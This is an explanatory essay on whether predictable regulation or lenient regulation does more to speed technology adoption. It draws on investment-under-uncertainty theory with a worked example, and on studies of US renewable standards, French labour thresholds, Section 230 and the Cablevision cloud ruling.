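# Does regulatory certainty speed technology adoption more than lenient rules do?

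## What regulatory certainty and lenient rules mean

Regulatory certainty is how well a firm can predict which rules will apply to it, what they require, how officials will enforce them and how long they will last. Stringency is how much a rule demands, which economists usually measure by the cost of complying or by what the rule forbids. A lenient rule demands little. Governments that want firms to adopt a new technology can make the rules easier to predict or more lenient. Firms often say that predictable rules would be enough, and that they can accept strict rules if the rules are clear.

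Regulatory certainty includes both clarity, which concerns what a rule requires now, and stability, which concerns whether the rule will last. A height limit for delivery drones that expires in a year, with no replacement announced, is clear but not stable. The rules need not be laws. *Regulation and Innovation*, by Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, adopts a 1997 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that includes informal rules, so a regulator's guidance document counts as well as a statute.

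Certainty and stringency can combine in any way, as some real cases show.

| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The EU's mandate of a single mobile-phone standard, GSM | The EU's AI Act while its technical standards were unfinished |
| Lenient | Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for users' posts | The US government's campaign against state AI laws |

The European cases come from *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026). The GSM mandate was very strict because it excluded rival standards, but firms knew which standard to build for. The United States let several standards compete. Under the AI Act, firms knew that demanding duties were coming, but the industry-written standards explaining how to meet them were late, so the EU postponed parts of the law.

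Section 230 lifts a legal burden. Courts have disagreed about its limits, but its core has been easy to state since it became law in 1996. The campaign against state AI laws also seeks lighter rules, but it makes them less predictable. In late 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. A firm in such a state could hope for leniency but could not know whether the state's law would still bind it a year later. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, warn that the order may disrupt innovation by creating this uncertainty.

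A strict rule can hurt or help a technology, depending on whom it binds. A strict safety rule for drones burdens anyone who wants to fly one. A high price on carbon emissions burdens coal plants and helps the makers of wind turbines, so lenient carbon rules slow the adoption of wind power.

### Five sources of doubt

A firm that complains of uncertainty may have any of five questions in mind.

- Will there be a rule at all? Stewart (2010), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, calls this policy uncertainty. It affects firms before any law exists. Some start preparing to comply. Others suspend investment, if the best plan with the rule contradicts the best plan without it.
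- What does the rule mean? Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates doubt about the law, doubt about the facts, and doubt about how the law applies to the facts. A software company may know the legal definition of a medical device and know exactly what its own program does, and still be unsure whether the program is a medical device.
- How long will approval take? A drug company may be confident that its product will pass and have no idea whether that will take two years or ten.
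- How will officials enforce the rule? The same text can produce very different treatment from one firm to the next.
- Will the rule last? A new government, a court or a scheduled review may undo it.

Enforcement is the easiest of these to overlook from a rich country, and the best measurements of it come from Africa. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2016) used World Bank surveys of 11,150 firms in 34 countries. The median wait for an operating licence ranged from one day in Rwanda to 21 days in Zambia and South Africa. Within a typical country, the gap between the fastest tenth of firms and the slowest tenth was 46 days. Ghana's median was four days, yet a quarter of its firms waited two weeks or more. Some of that spread must reflect different kinds of business or faulty memory, but a firm that knew the average wait would still have known little about how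 long its own licence would take.

The remedies differ too. A guidance document can settle what a rule means, but not whether the next government will keep it. A legal deadline for approvals helps reduce delay but does not make the rule any clearer.

### Why the two effects are hard to separate

Most reforms change certainty and stringency together. Stewart describes how firms in the early US market for genetically engineered microbes faced rules that were demanding and hard to interpret. As regulators gained experience, they clarified and streamlined the rules, and innovation recovered. That history doesn't show how much of the recovery came from clearer rules and how much from a lighter burden. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen add that economic and political shifts usually accompany regulatory changes.

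Strict rules can also create uncertainty. Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues found that the gap between the official and actual time a procedure took grew with the burden of the formal rule. Heavy requirements give firms more reason to seek exemptions and give officials more to bargain with. A country with strict rules will therefore tend to apply them unpredictably, even if its government never changes them.

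Many studies measure stringency by compliance costs, but these also include the cost of working out unclear rules. *Taxonomy of Regulatory Types and Their Impacts on Innovation* (McEntaggart, Etienne and colleagues, 2020), a review for the UK government, gives the hypothetical example of a rule that requires all research staff to take a lengthy training course. Part of a firm's compliance cost is the time it spends working out what the rule requires, so clearer wording would lower the cost without reducing the training. The rule also makes each future researcher more expensive, so the firm may hire fewer. Certainty mostly affects those hiring plans, because the firm has to predict the rule to plan around it.

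Asking for "clarity" sounds better than asking for less regulation, and people use the word for both predictable rules and lenient ones. President Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state AI laws was partly about predictability, but the order that followed singled out the burdensome laws. Requests for certainty can also favour stricter rules. *Carbon VIX* (Fuchs, Stroebel and Terstegge, 2026) cites a joint statement by 16 European energy firms in which a chief executive asked for a minimum carbon price because it would reduce "volatility and uncertainty". A binding minimum would do that, but it would also make emissions more expensive and offshore wind more profitable. A firm's request for certainty is therefore weak evidence that certainty would change its behaviour.

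### Research designs that can separate them

Much of the research relies on difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose a regulator in one region publishes guidance on a diagnostic tool, and the share of clinics there that use the tool rises from 20% to 35%. In a neighbouring region with no guidance, it rises from 16% to 24%. The method subtracts the second region's 8-point rise from the first region's 15-point rise, which gives an estimate of 7 points for the effect of the guidance. This accounts for the growth that was happening anyway and for the first region's higher starting share.

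That figure depends on the assumption that both regions would have seen the same rise without the guidance. The method also measures the effect of the whole event. If the regulator dropped a testing requirement on the same day, the 7 points would include the effects of both clarity and leniency, and the method could not separate them. Researchers therefore look for events that change one but not the other.

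Guidance issued without a change in the rule is the most direct test of the effect of clarity, because firms learn what their legal duty means while the duty itself stays the same. But guidance can alter the duty in practice. Meyers and de Streel complain that EU firms, and tacitly some regulators, treat guidance as the only safe way to comply, which turns advice into a detailed new rule.

A long-settled rule that binds only some firms helps separate the effect of strictness from the effect of uncertainty. If a rule has applied for ten years to companies with more than 50 employees, everyone has had time to learn it and few expect it to change, so uncertainty about the rule is unlikely to explain a difference in adoption between companies with 45 and 55 employees. Other differences between the companies could explain it, particularly if some stay small to avoid the rule.

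A court challenge makes a rule's future uncertain without changing its text, but it also changes the rule's expected cost. Suppose a rule will cost a firm $10 million, and a lawsuit then creates an even chance that the rule will be struck down. The firm is less certain, but its expected cost has also halved, to $5 million. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, a researcher would need to compare a sure cost of $10 million with an even chance of zero or $20 million, which court challenges seldom make possible. How much a researcher can learn from a challenge depends on whom the rule binds. If the rule burdens the technology under study, the hope of leniency should speed adoption and uncertainty should slow it, so a fall in adoption means that uncertainty had the larger effect. If the rule forces firms to buy the technology, as a pollution limit forces plants to buy filters, both hope and uncertainty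 give firms reason to wait, so a fall in purchases can't show which was responsible.

Surveys can ask firms for their reasons, but the answers shift with the wording. In the World Bank's surveys of 2002 to 2005, 60% of African firms called "economic and regulatory policy uncertainty" an obstacle to growth. Later rounds asked about "political uncertainty" instead, and the ratings were much lower. Questions about a concrete case work better, such as one reported by Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues about an invented businessman who routinely adds a bribe to his yearly licence application. In Zambia, Mozambique and Mali, more than half of firms called this a minor obstacle or none, which suggests that a predictable cost bothers them less than the word "corruption" would imply. In Nigeria, where the question followed several others about corruption, about 80% called it major or severe.

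Where there is no suitable event to study, researchers can measure the burden of regulation and its unpredictability separately and see which one tracks the outcome. Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues grouped similar firms by place, sector and size. Employment grew more slowly in groups where the time managers spent with officials varied more, but faster in groups where the average time was higher. This fits the view that unpredictability does the harm. But variation among firms is a rough measure of uncertainty, because a well-connected firm may know that officials will deal with it quickly.

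Fuchs and colleagues did something similar with the EU's carbon market. They took the carbon price as the level of the burden and the price of options on carbon permits as a gauge of how much traders expected the price to swing. They then followed the shares of 201 companies that sell the means of cutting emissions. From 2018 to 2022, when carbon averaged about €40 a tonne, a typical increase in the price raised these companies' weekly returns by 0.12 percentage points relative to other firms, and a typical increase in uncertainty lowered them by 0.13. From 2013 to 2017, when carbon cost about €6, neither had a detectable effect. So doubt about a rule may matter little until the rule is strict enough to hurt. (Carbon prices also swing with the economy, so not all of this uncertainty is about regulation.)

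Sinclair and Xie's *Sentiment and Uncertainty about Regulation* used US news from 1985 to 2020 to build monthly indexes of how favourably articles wrote about regulation and how much uncertainty they expressed about it. Worse sentiment preceded large and lasting falls in output and employment, while greater uncertainty preceded only temporary falls. In later slides, Xie called the effect of uncertainty "nonsignificant or transitory". Sentiment is not a measure of stringency, since coverage can be negative because a rule is unclear, but the results are a reason not to assume that uncertainty always matters most.

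### Adoption, investment and invention

These studies also measure different things: jobs, share prices, licences and output. Adoption means firms or people using a technology. Stewart, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, distinguishes invention (the first development of an idea), innovation (its first commercial success) and diffusion (its spread). Adoption is part of diffusion, whereas patents measure invention. Research budgets and venture funding measure what people are willing to spend in the hope of a later product, and may be weak evidence of who is using existing products.

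Research spending and patent filings, two measures of innovation, can move in opposite directions. According to a 2005 study that Stewart reviews, pharmaceutical and biotech firms cut research spending by about $1 billion when the Clinton administration proposed a health reform in 1993 that threatened drug prices, but their patent filings rose sharply. One guess in the study is that firms filed patents as an inexpensive way to show investors they were still active. Someone looking only at patents would have concluded that the threat of regulation was good for innovation. An earlier study of US manufacturing, also in Stewart's review, found that higher environmental compliance costs went with more research spending but had no relationship with patents. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen point out that research spending is itself ambiguous, because some of it may go toward compliance.

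Findings about investment may also fail to apply to adoption because some technologies are easy to stop using. A company that builds a factory can't get its money back if the rules turn out badly, so it has reason to wait until it knows more. A company that rents software by the month can cancel, so the same uncertainty may barely affect its decision, although a ban would stop both.

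## The case that clear rules matter more

People who hold that clear rules matter more accept that strict rules cost money, but they argue that a firm can plan around a known cost by raising its prices or redesigning its product. A firm that doesn't know the cost can do neither with confidence, so it puts off the decision. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, writing in April 2026 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, call regulatory uncertainty "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". They advise governments to pass stable national laws, enforce them predictably and help small firms understand them, because small firms have less money and fewer legal staff to get them through a period of uncertainty.

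The position draws on a theory of investment from the 1980s and on studies of how firms behaved when the rules were uncertain. The theory explains why a sensible firm would put off a profitable project.

### The value of waiting

The usual test of an investment is whether its expected returns exceed its cost. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1983) argued that this test fails when a firm cannot get its money back and can learn more by waiting. A firm that waits loses something, such as a year's output, but gains a chance to avoid a mistake.

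The working paper behind the article, Bernanke (1980), states the resulting rule. A firm should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that news will soon show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. The rule holds even for investors who enjoy risk. A firm can therefore be right to postpone a project with a very large expected profit while going ahead with another whose expected profit is small.

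*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) turned this reasoning into a general theory that also covers hiring and product development. It treats a chance to invest as similar to a financial option, which is a right to buy an asset later at a set price. A firm that invests today uses up its option, so the investment must earn enough to cover that loss as well as the money spent. The value of waiting is what the firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment until it knows more.

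### A worked example

Suppose a project costs a firm 100, which it can't recover. The project pays the same amount every year forever, starting one year after the firm invests. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year, so the project breaks even if it pays 10 a year, because those payments are worth 100 today. The project would pay 16 a year under a light rule and 8 under a strict one. The two rules are equally likely, and the regulator will announce its choice in a year.

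If the firm invests today, it can expect an average of 12 a year, which is worth 120. Subtracting the cost of 100 leaves an expected profit of 20, so the firm should go ahead by the usual test.

If the firm waits, it will invest only if the regulator chooses the light rule, which would earn it 160 − 100 = 60. Under the strict rule, investing would lose 20. A 50% chance of earning 60 in a year is worth 0.5 × 60 / 1.1 = 27.3 today. That is more than the expected gain of 20 from investing now, so the firm waits.

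Bernanke's rule gives the same answer and explains the difference. In next year's money, waiting costs the firm only 2, because it misses a first payment that averages 12 but earns 10 by investing its 100 elsewhere. Waiting also lets it avoid a 50% chance of losing 20, which is worth 10.

Suppose instead that the regulator announces today that the rule will be a compromise under which the project pays 12. The average burden is the same as before, but the firm no longer faces any uncertainty. The project is worth 20 now and only 18.2 if the firm waits a year, so the firm invests at once. It would do the same under any certain rule that lets the project pay more than 10. The main argument for clarity is therefore that a certain rule can be somewhat stricter than the average of the two uncertain ones and still bring investment sooner.

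| What the firm knows | Value of investing now | Value of waiting | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project will pay 16 or 8, and the firm will learn which in a year | 20 | 27.3 | Waits |
| The project will pay 12 | 20 | 18.2 | Invests now |
| The project will pay 8 | −20 | 0 | Never invests |
| The project will pay 16 or 8, and the firm will learn which in five years | 20 | 18.6 | Invests now |

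In this example, though, the firm can live with a strict, clear rule only if the project still pays more than 10 under it. If the firm is certain that the project will pay 8, it will never invest, whereas under uncertainty there was an even chance that it would invest a year later.

Announcing the regulator's choice today instead of in a year doesn't produce the compromise either. The firm just learns sooner whether the project will pay 16 or 8. If it will pay 16, the firm invests a year earlier, and if it will pay 8, the firm never invests. To be sure of getting the investment, the regulator has to choose a rule under which the project is profitable.

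The investment opportunity is worth 27.3 to the firm's owners while the rule is in doubt but only 20 under the compromise, because the rule may turn out to be light, and the firm can decline to invest if it is strict. Announcing the compromise would make the firm invest soonest but leave its owners worse off, so what firms ask for may be a poor guide to which policy speeds adoption.

### How much leniency clarity is worth

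The same numbers can be used to calculate how much leniency would make up for a lack of clarity. Suppose the doubt stays, and the regulator softens both possible rules by the same amount. This makes investing now more attractive relative to waiting, because a firm that has already invested collects the extra money under either rule, while a firm that waits will collect it only under the light one. The two choices become equally good when both payoffs rise by about 1.33 a year, to 17.33 and 9.33. In this example, a regulator that can't remove the doubt has to raise the average payoff by about 11% to get the same prompt investment.

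The 11% depends heavily on how far apart the possible rules are. If the project would pay 20 under the light rule and 4 under the strict one, the average is still 12, but both payoffs would have to rise by about 4.67, or 39% of the average, for the firm to invest at once. If it would pay 14 under the light rule and 10 under the strict one, the firm can't lose money under either, so it invests at once and clarity is worth nothing.

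It also matters which rule the regulator softens. Softening only the strict rule, so that the project pays 9.45 instead of 8, is enough to make the firm invest now. Softening only the light rule barely helps: its payoff would have to double, from 16 to 32. The economist Yishay Maoz describes the general result, which Bernanke called the "bad news principle". For a given current return, a firm's willingness to invest today depends only on how bad the possible bad news is. (The light rule matters slightly in this example because it raises the average first payment, which a waiting firm would miss.)

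A regulator can therefore speed up investment without settling every detail of a rule. If it promised only that the project would pay between 9.6 and 14.4, with the average still at 12, the firm would have no reason to wait. A published ceiling on compliance costs might remove the reason to wait long before the full rule was ready.

Uncertainty can delay investment even when no option would lose money. In a working paper, Bernanke imagines an energy-importing country whose foreign suppliers have formed a cartel that may not last. Firms there can buy energy-intensive machines, which do very well if the cartel collapses and poorly if it survives, or energy-saving machines, which do moderately well either way. Both kinds are sure to make some money, and idle cash earns nothing, but Bernanke shows that firms may still buy neither while the cartel's future is in doubt, because they fear being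 stuck with the wrong machines. Once the cartel has lasted long enough to seem permanent, they spend their savings on energy-saving machines all at once. A power company that is unsure whether a carbon price will last faces much the same choice between a gas plant and a wind farm.

### When doubt does not delay investment

Now suppose the regulator will take five years to choose, and the project's payments average 12 in the meantime. If the firm waits, it has a 50% chance of making 60, which will be worth 30 on the day of the announcement. But 30 in five years is worth only 30 / 1.1⁵ = 18.6 today, less than the 20 from investing now. The firm therefore invests now, even though it knows no more about the rule than before.

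Bernanke concluded that uncertainty affects a firm's decision to invest only if the firm expects it to end soon. This undercuts the broader claim that unstable rules always slow adoption. If a country's rules will always change unpredictably, a firm learns nothing by waiting and so has no reason to wait. In this theory, the most damaging uncertainty is the kind that always seems about to end, as when a regulator promises guidance next spring and makes the same promise a year later. Lasting instability can still hurt firms because, as Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen point out, unpredictable enforcement makes it more expensive for them to raise money.

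Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, models a firm that knows the government will change a tax but not what the new rate will be. If the change is far off, the firm keeps investing at first. As the date nears, it stops investing and stores up cash and projects. When it learns the new rate, it carries out the stored projects together, and the lower the rate, the bigger the burst of investment. The worked example follows the same pattern. With four years to go, waiting is worth 20.5, so a firm that gets a new project each year would start this year's at once and hold back next year's.

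Stokey adds a condition that matters for new technology. Waiting makes sense for a firm only if the opportunity will probably still be there later, as with a plot of land it already owns. If any rival could take the project at once, firms would compete to be first and none would delay. In the worked example, a firm would do better to invest immediately if it saw more than about a 27% chance of losing the project to a rival during the year.

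So the theory predicts that uncertainty about rules will delay adoption under particular conditions: firms can't recover their spending, expect a decision soon, fear it will be a bad one and have little to fear from rivals. It also predicts that much of the lost investment will return once regulators decide, provided firms get rules they can tolerate.

### Renewable energy in US states

Many US states have passed renewable portfolio standards, which require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from sources such as wind and sun. These standards create demand for wind farms, but a wind farm is expensive, hard to move, and worth much less if the state abandons its standard. In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) used real investment decisions to test whether firms responded less to these standards where the law seemed likely to change.

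No published data give the odds that a state will repeal a standard, so Fabrizio looked at whether states had repealed laws restructuring their electricity industries. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed such laws, and eight of them repealed those laws between 2001 and 2007. Fabrizio took a repeal as a sign that energy law in that state was unstable, then used a difference-in-differences comparison to test whether renewable building grew less after a standard was adopted in those states than in states without a repeal.

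*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), an earlier presentation of the research, covers 49 states from 1990 to 2010 and gives these yearly averages for the states that adopted standards.

| | New renewable capacity per state before the standard (megawatts a year) | After the standard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with no repeal | 28 | 204 | 176 |
| States with a repeal | 45 | 108 | 63 |

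The states with a repeal started ahead and ended well behind. After Fabrizio adjusted for electricity prices, population, political leanings, existing renewable capacity and other differences, a standard's proportional effect on building was about three quarters smaller in states with a repeal. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 40% to 90%, but even a 40% reduction is large. In the states with a repeal, Fabrizio could not detect any increase in building due to the standard.

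Fabrizio's evidence suggests that firms built less in those states because they doubted the law, rather than because the states had less wind or more hostile neighbours. Some wind farms serve demand created by the home state's own standard, and others serve demand created by standards elsewhere in the region. Poor sites should have reduced both kinds of building, but only building for the home state's standard fell short. Fabrizio also found that the states with a repeal did not differ from the others in the standards they had passed, or in other ways that would affect investment. The results were similar when Fabrizio predicted the chance of a repeal from a state's institutions, such as whether voters elect the officials who regulate utilities.

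This is good evidence that stability matters. It provides little evidence about clarity, since a standard that names a percentage and a year is already clear. It also doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because a likely repeal lowers a wind farm's expected earnings too. Suppose the project in the worked example pays 12 a year with a standard and 8 without one. An even chance of repeal cuts its average payoff to 10, which eliminates the expected profit even for a firm that cannot delay investing. This fall in expected earnings may explain some of the missing investment in Fabrizio's data.

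As one measure of how demanding each state's standard was, Fabrizio also calculated how much more renewable power it required than the state already had. A bigger gap drew more new building in states without a repeal, but the effect was nearly nine tenths smaller in states with one. Demanding standards therefore worked mostly where firms expected them to last. On this evidence, stability and stringency each did little without the other, so it makes little sense to ask which matters more.

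Holburn (2012) reached a similar view by comparing Texas and Ontario. Texas passed a standard in 1999 that led to a target of 5,880 megawatts of renewable capacity by 2015, and had far surpassed it by 2010. Ontario set a target in 2003 of 2,700 megawatts by 2010 and barely got halfway. Holburn attributes this partly to greater regulatory risk in Ontario, but accepts that economic, social and environmental differences may have contributed. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

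### Does consistent evidence mean a larger effect?

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen also cite evidence that the first medical device of a new kind spends about a third longer in US review than later ones, and that doubt about the rules in nanomedicine slowed the path from research to products. *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?* (Kwon, Youtie and colleagues, 2022) reviews other studies with similar findings. In one, Teeter and Sandberg studied 300 organisations subject to Australia's clean energy law and found that doubt about the law pushed them from long-term towards short-term investments. This fits the theory, since short-term investments are easier to abandon. In another, Rivera and Oh found that multinational companies entered more markets as uncertainty about environmental rules fell.

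By contrast, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen call the evidence on regulation itself mixed. Some researchers found that the EU's data protection law reduced venture funding, while others found that it created demand for privacy technology. Europe has fewer large technology firms than the United States, but it also has less venture capital and a patchwork of national legal systems. Most start-ups fail for reasons unrelated to regulation. Because the evidence of harm is consistent for uncertainty but mixed for regulation, they conclude that uncertainty does far more harm.

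The conclusion doesn't follow, because agreement among studies shows the usual direction of an effect, not its size. For example, five studies of uncertainty might find falls in investment of 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 3%, while five studies of strict rules find changes of −30%, −20%, −5%, +5% and +10%. The findings on uncertainty would be consistent and those on strictness mixed, yet the average fall from strict rules would be 8%, four times the average fall from uncertainty.

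We would also expect studies of different strict rules to find mixed results if each rule had a large effect, because those effects can run in opposite directions. A rule that burdens one technology often helps its rival, as a carbon price helps wind power. Meyers and de Streel argue that a rule aimed at a real market failure can increase innovation by making it less risky or by strengthening competition, while a badly designed rule can protect established firms and divert money into compliance. Uncertainty about a rule has fewer ways to encourage adoption.

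The commentary doesn't compare the effects of regulatory burden and uncertainty in the same units. Its main figure for burden is an 8% fall in profits among firms heavily exposed to the EU's data protection law. Its main figure for uncertainty is the one-third longer review time for new devices. Nobody can rank the two without knowing what the longer wait cost. One of its examples of harmful uncertainty concerns monetary policy, which is not regulation. The commentary also suggests that some of the harm from the EU law came from doubt about how to comply. That may well be right, but then the studies of that law measure burden and doubt together and can't show which did more harm.

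Research on uncertainty is also less consistent than the commentary implies. Kwon and colleagues, whose own results support the case for clarity, describe earlier work as "somewhat mixed" and cite studies in which firms responded to uncertainty by lobbying, hedging or innovating more. Stokey also reviewed attempts to measure how bouts of uncertainty affect whole economies, and reported that some found substantial effects and others small ones.

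Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen want stable laws, but they also want pilot programmes and continuing talks so that rules can adjust as technology changes. Kwon and colleagues warn of a possible trade-off, because firms find it harder to predict rules that regulators can easily adapt.

A fair ranking of burden and uncertainty needs studies that measure both, and those studies give the Brookings position little support. In the EU carbon market, Fuchs and colleagues found that the two had effects of almost equal size. For the US economy, Xie judged in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Sentiment and Uncertainty under the Trump Administration* that the tone of news about regulation matters more than uncertainty about it, though tone is a poor measure of strictness. Sinclair and Xie found that output falls temporarily after bouts of uncertainty, much as Bernanke and Stokey would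 predict, since firms that have been waiting eventually invest. Even a temporary fall matters when the goal is to have a technology adopted quickly.

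## The case that lenient rules matter more

People who think leniency matters more point out that the cost of complying lasts as long as the rule does, while uncertainty about the rule ends when the regulator decides. Advance notice lets a firm plan for the cost, but the firm still has to pay it. In the worked example, the firm never invested when it was certain the project would pay 8 a year.

That example had only one project, so a known cost either stopped it or made no difference. A real firm has many possible projects, some of them barely profitable, and even a small, clear, permanent cost will make the weakest ones unprofitable.

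Costs that don't vary with a firm's size hurt small firms most. Suppose a software tool saves a company $500 a year per employee, and a rule requires every company that uses it to pay for a $50,000 audit each year. Only companies with more than 100 employees will gain from the tool, and publishing the rule five years ahead would not help the smaller ones. Cutting the audit's cost to $25,000 would make the tool worthwhile for any company with more than 50 employees.

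A ban is the extreme case. It can be perfectly clear and permanent, and if officials enforce it, nobody adopts the technology.

### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) argues that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default", without officials' prior approval. He thinks anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance should have to show that it would do serious harm. Thierer wrote in 2020 that people should generally consider innovations "innocent until proven guilty" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

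Thierer accepts that governments may sometimes act in advance, but says they should first weigh the costs and benefits in each case. Otherwise, he thinks society should deal with harms as they appear, through lawsuits, existing consumer-protection law, education and social pressure.

The main argument is about opportunity cost, the benefits people give up when they choose one course over another. Following the 19th-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, Thierer argues that policy analysts notice a rule's immediate effects but often miss the unseen ones. Victims of a harmful product can complain if a regulator allows it, but people who would have benefited from a product the regulator blocked may never know it.

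Thierer's chief example is the early internet. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that it was illegal to use the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, for "anything which is not in direct support of government business". The US government opened the internet to commerce in the early 1990s, and online shops, search engines and social networks followed. The old rule was already clear, so greater clarity probably doesn't explain the growth. But web browsers and cheaper home computers arrived at about the same time, and Thierer offers no comparison that separates their effects from the effect of lifting the ban.

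Thierer also wants rules to be predictable, arguing that entrepreneurs need a "clear green light" and that politicians should commit to giving them one. Thierer praises the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for online commerce, under which any necessary government involvement was meant to support a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". Dropping a requirement for permission can itself reduce uncertainty, because a firm no longer has to guess how long approval will take or what officials will decide. The policies Thierer admires were therefore both lenient and fairly predictable, so we can't tell from their success which quality mattered more.

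### A known burden in France

A burden that firms have known about for years is a better test. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French labour rules that apply once a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties.

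These rules applied throughout the study period, 1994 to 2007, and officials and unions enforced them strictly. Firms evidently knew about them, because companies cluster just under 50 employees in France but not in the US. Any effect on innovation should therefore come almost entirely from the burden of the rules.

The researchers matched patents to tax records for 182,347 companies that had 10 to 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of companies with a patent rose steadily with size, dropped for those just below 50 employees, then rose more slowly among larger companies. Since that pattern could have other causes, the researchers also looked at what manufacturers did when foreign demand for their exports grew. A 10% increase in market size raised patents by about 1.1% on average, but companies with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less. They seem to have held back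 because growth would have pushed them over the 50-employee threshold.

To estimate the national effect, Aghion and colleagues modelled the rules as a tax that takes a share τ of the profits of every company with 50 or more employees. In the model, such a company's rate of innovation per product is (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)) times that of a small company, where η describes how steeply research costs rise as a company tries to innovate faster. The patent data gave a ratio of 0.949. Earlier research suggested that η is about 1.5, so (1 − τ)² = 0.949 and τ is about 2.6%. In the model, a tax of that size lowers total innovation by 5.7% and cuts France's annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

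That estimate is very imprecise. When the researchers allowed for statistical error in the patent data, the middle half of their results ran from about 1% to 10.5%. Setting η to 1.3 raised the estimated loss to 9.2%, and setting it to 2 lowered the estimate to 2.9%.

Some companies may also under-report their staff to avoid the rules. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu argue that the bulge at 49 employees looks smaller in social security records because those are harder to manipulate. Aghion and colleagues reply that their national estimate compares companies with fewer than 45 employees to those with 50 or more, so it doesn't depend on accurate counts just below the threshold.

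The burden seems to have deterred only minor innovations. Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect on the most-cited tenth of patents. They argue that a company just below the threshold will accept the extra duties for a breakthrough but not for a small improvement. We would expect this if a known cost mostly eliminates projects that were barely worth doing.

Patents measure invention rather than adoption, and the rules could have the opposite effect on adoption. When demand grew, companies just below the threshold became more likely to file automation patents, perhaps because automation lets a company produce more without hiring. A strict labour rule might therefore speed up the adoption of labour-saving machines, even as it slows other innovation. The study also leaves out what workers gained from the rules, such as more say in how their company is run.

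Studies of other labour laws have had mixed results. According to Aghion and colleagues, one found that innovation rose in Spain after a reform relaxed a similar size-based rule, while another found that it rose in US states that gave workers more protection against dismissal.

The French study is good evidence that even clear rules can cause losses for firms. It can't show that leniency matters more than certainty, because it doesn't measure how much harm uncertainty about the rules would have done.

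### Section 230

Thierer credits much of the internet's growth to Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. Congress passed it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, after two courts had treated similar companies differently.

Both cases involved early online services whose users posted defamatory statements. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a kind of electronic library. CompuServe therefore faced only the lighter standard of liability for distributors (Feira, Fox and colleagues, 2022, *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*). According to the digital-rights group EFF, it escaped liability because it had not reviewed the posts before they appeared. In 1995 a New York state court held Prodigy, which did moderate its bulletin boards, to the stricter standard for publishers. A platform could therefore increase its legal risk by trying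 to remove harmful posts.

The free-speech group FIRE describes the result as both uncertainty and "massive potential liability". Section 230 reduced both by barring courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided, and by protecting platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* notes that the law has exceptions and that platforms remain liable for content they develop themselves.

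Congress could have removed the doubt by applying the Prodigy standard everywhere. Platforms would have known what they were liable for, but many would probably have stopped hosting users' posts or checked every post before publishing it. This suggests clarity alone would not have been enough to speed adoption. But a lenient standard that courts applied inconsistently would also have left investors worried about the next lawsuit. Researchers can't easily separate the two effects, because the law covered the whole country at once while the web was growing quickly for other reasons.

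### The Cablevision ruling

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would store customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television companies and other copyright holders sued. A district court ruled against Cablevision in March 2007, but an appeals court reversed that decision in August 2008.

The case also mattered to cloud computing start-ups, because many of them stored customers' files, including copyrighted ones. Their investors had reason to worry because backers of the music-sharing service Napster had settled copyright claims in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated nine-figure sum.

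*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) compared venture capital investment in cloud companies in the United States and the EU, where the ruling did not apply. Average quarterly investment in the United States rose by 41%, from $131.0 million in the ten quarters before the ruling to $184.7 million in the ten quarters starting with the ruling. In the EU it rose by 27%, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million.

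After accounting for trends in other technology investment, Lerner and Rafert estimated that the ruling, together with unfavourable ones in France and Germany, added $728 million to $1.3 billion to US investment over two and a half years. The exact figure is doubtful because even the lower estimate exceeds the entire observed US rise of about $540 million, which implies that US cloud investment would otherwise have fallen.

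Differences between companies suggest that there was some effect. Investment rose in firms that store customers' files, but Lerner and Rafert could not detect a rise in firms that rent out finished software, which faced less copyright risk.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that helped fund the research, presented an early version as evidence that "more legal certainty about liability" can increase investment. IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011) reported the same findings as an effect of lower liability. Both descriptions fit, because start-ups learned from the ruling that a risky practice was probably legal. In the worked example, the firm invests at once whether it learns that the rule will be light or that it will be a compromise. An outsider who sees it invest after a light rule therefore can't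 tell whether it needed a lenient rule or only needed to know what the rule would be.

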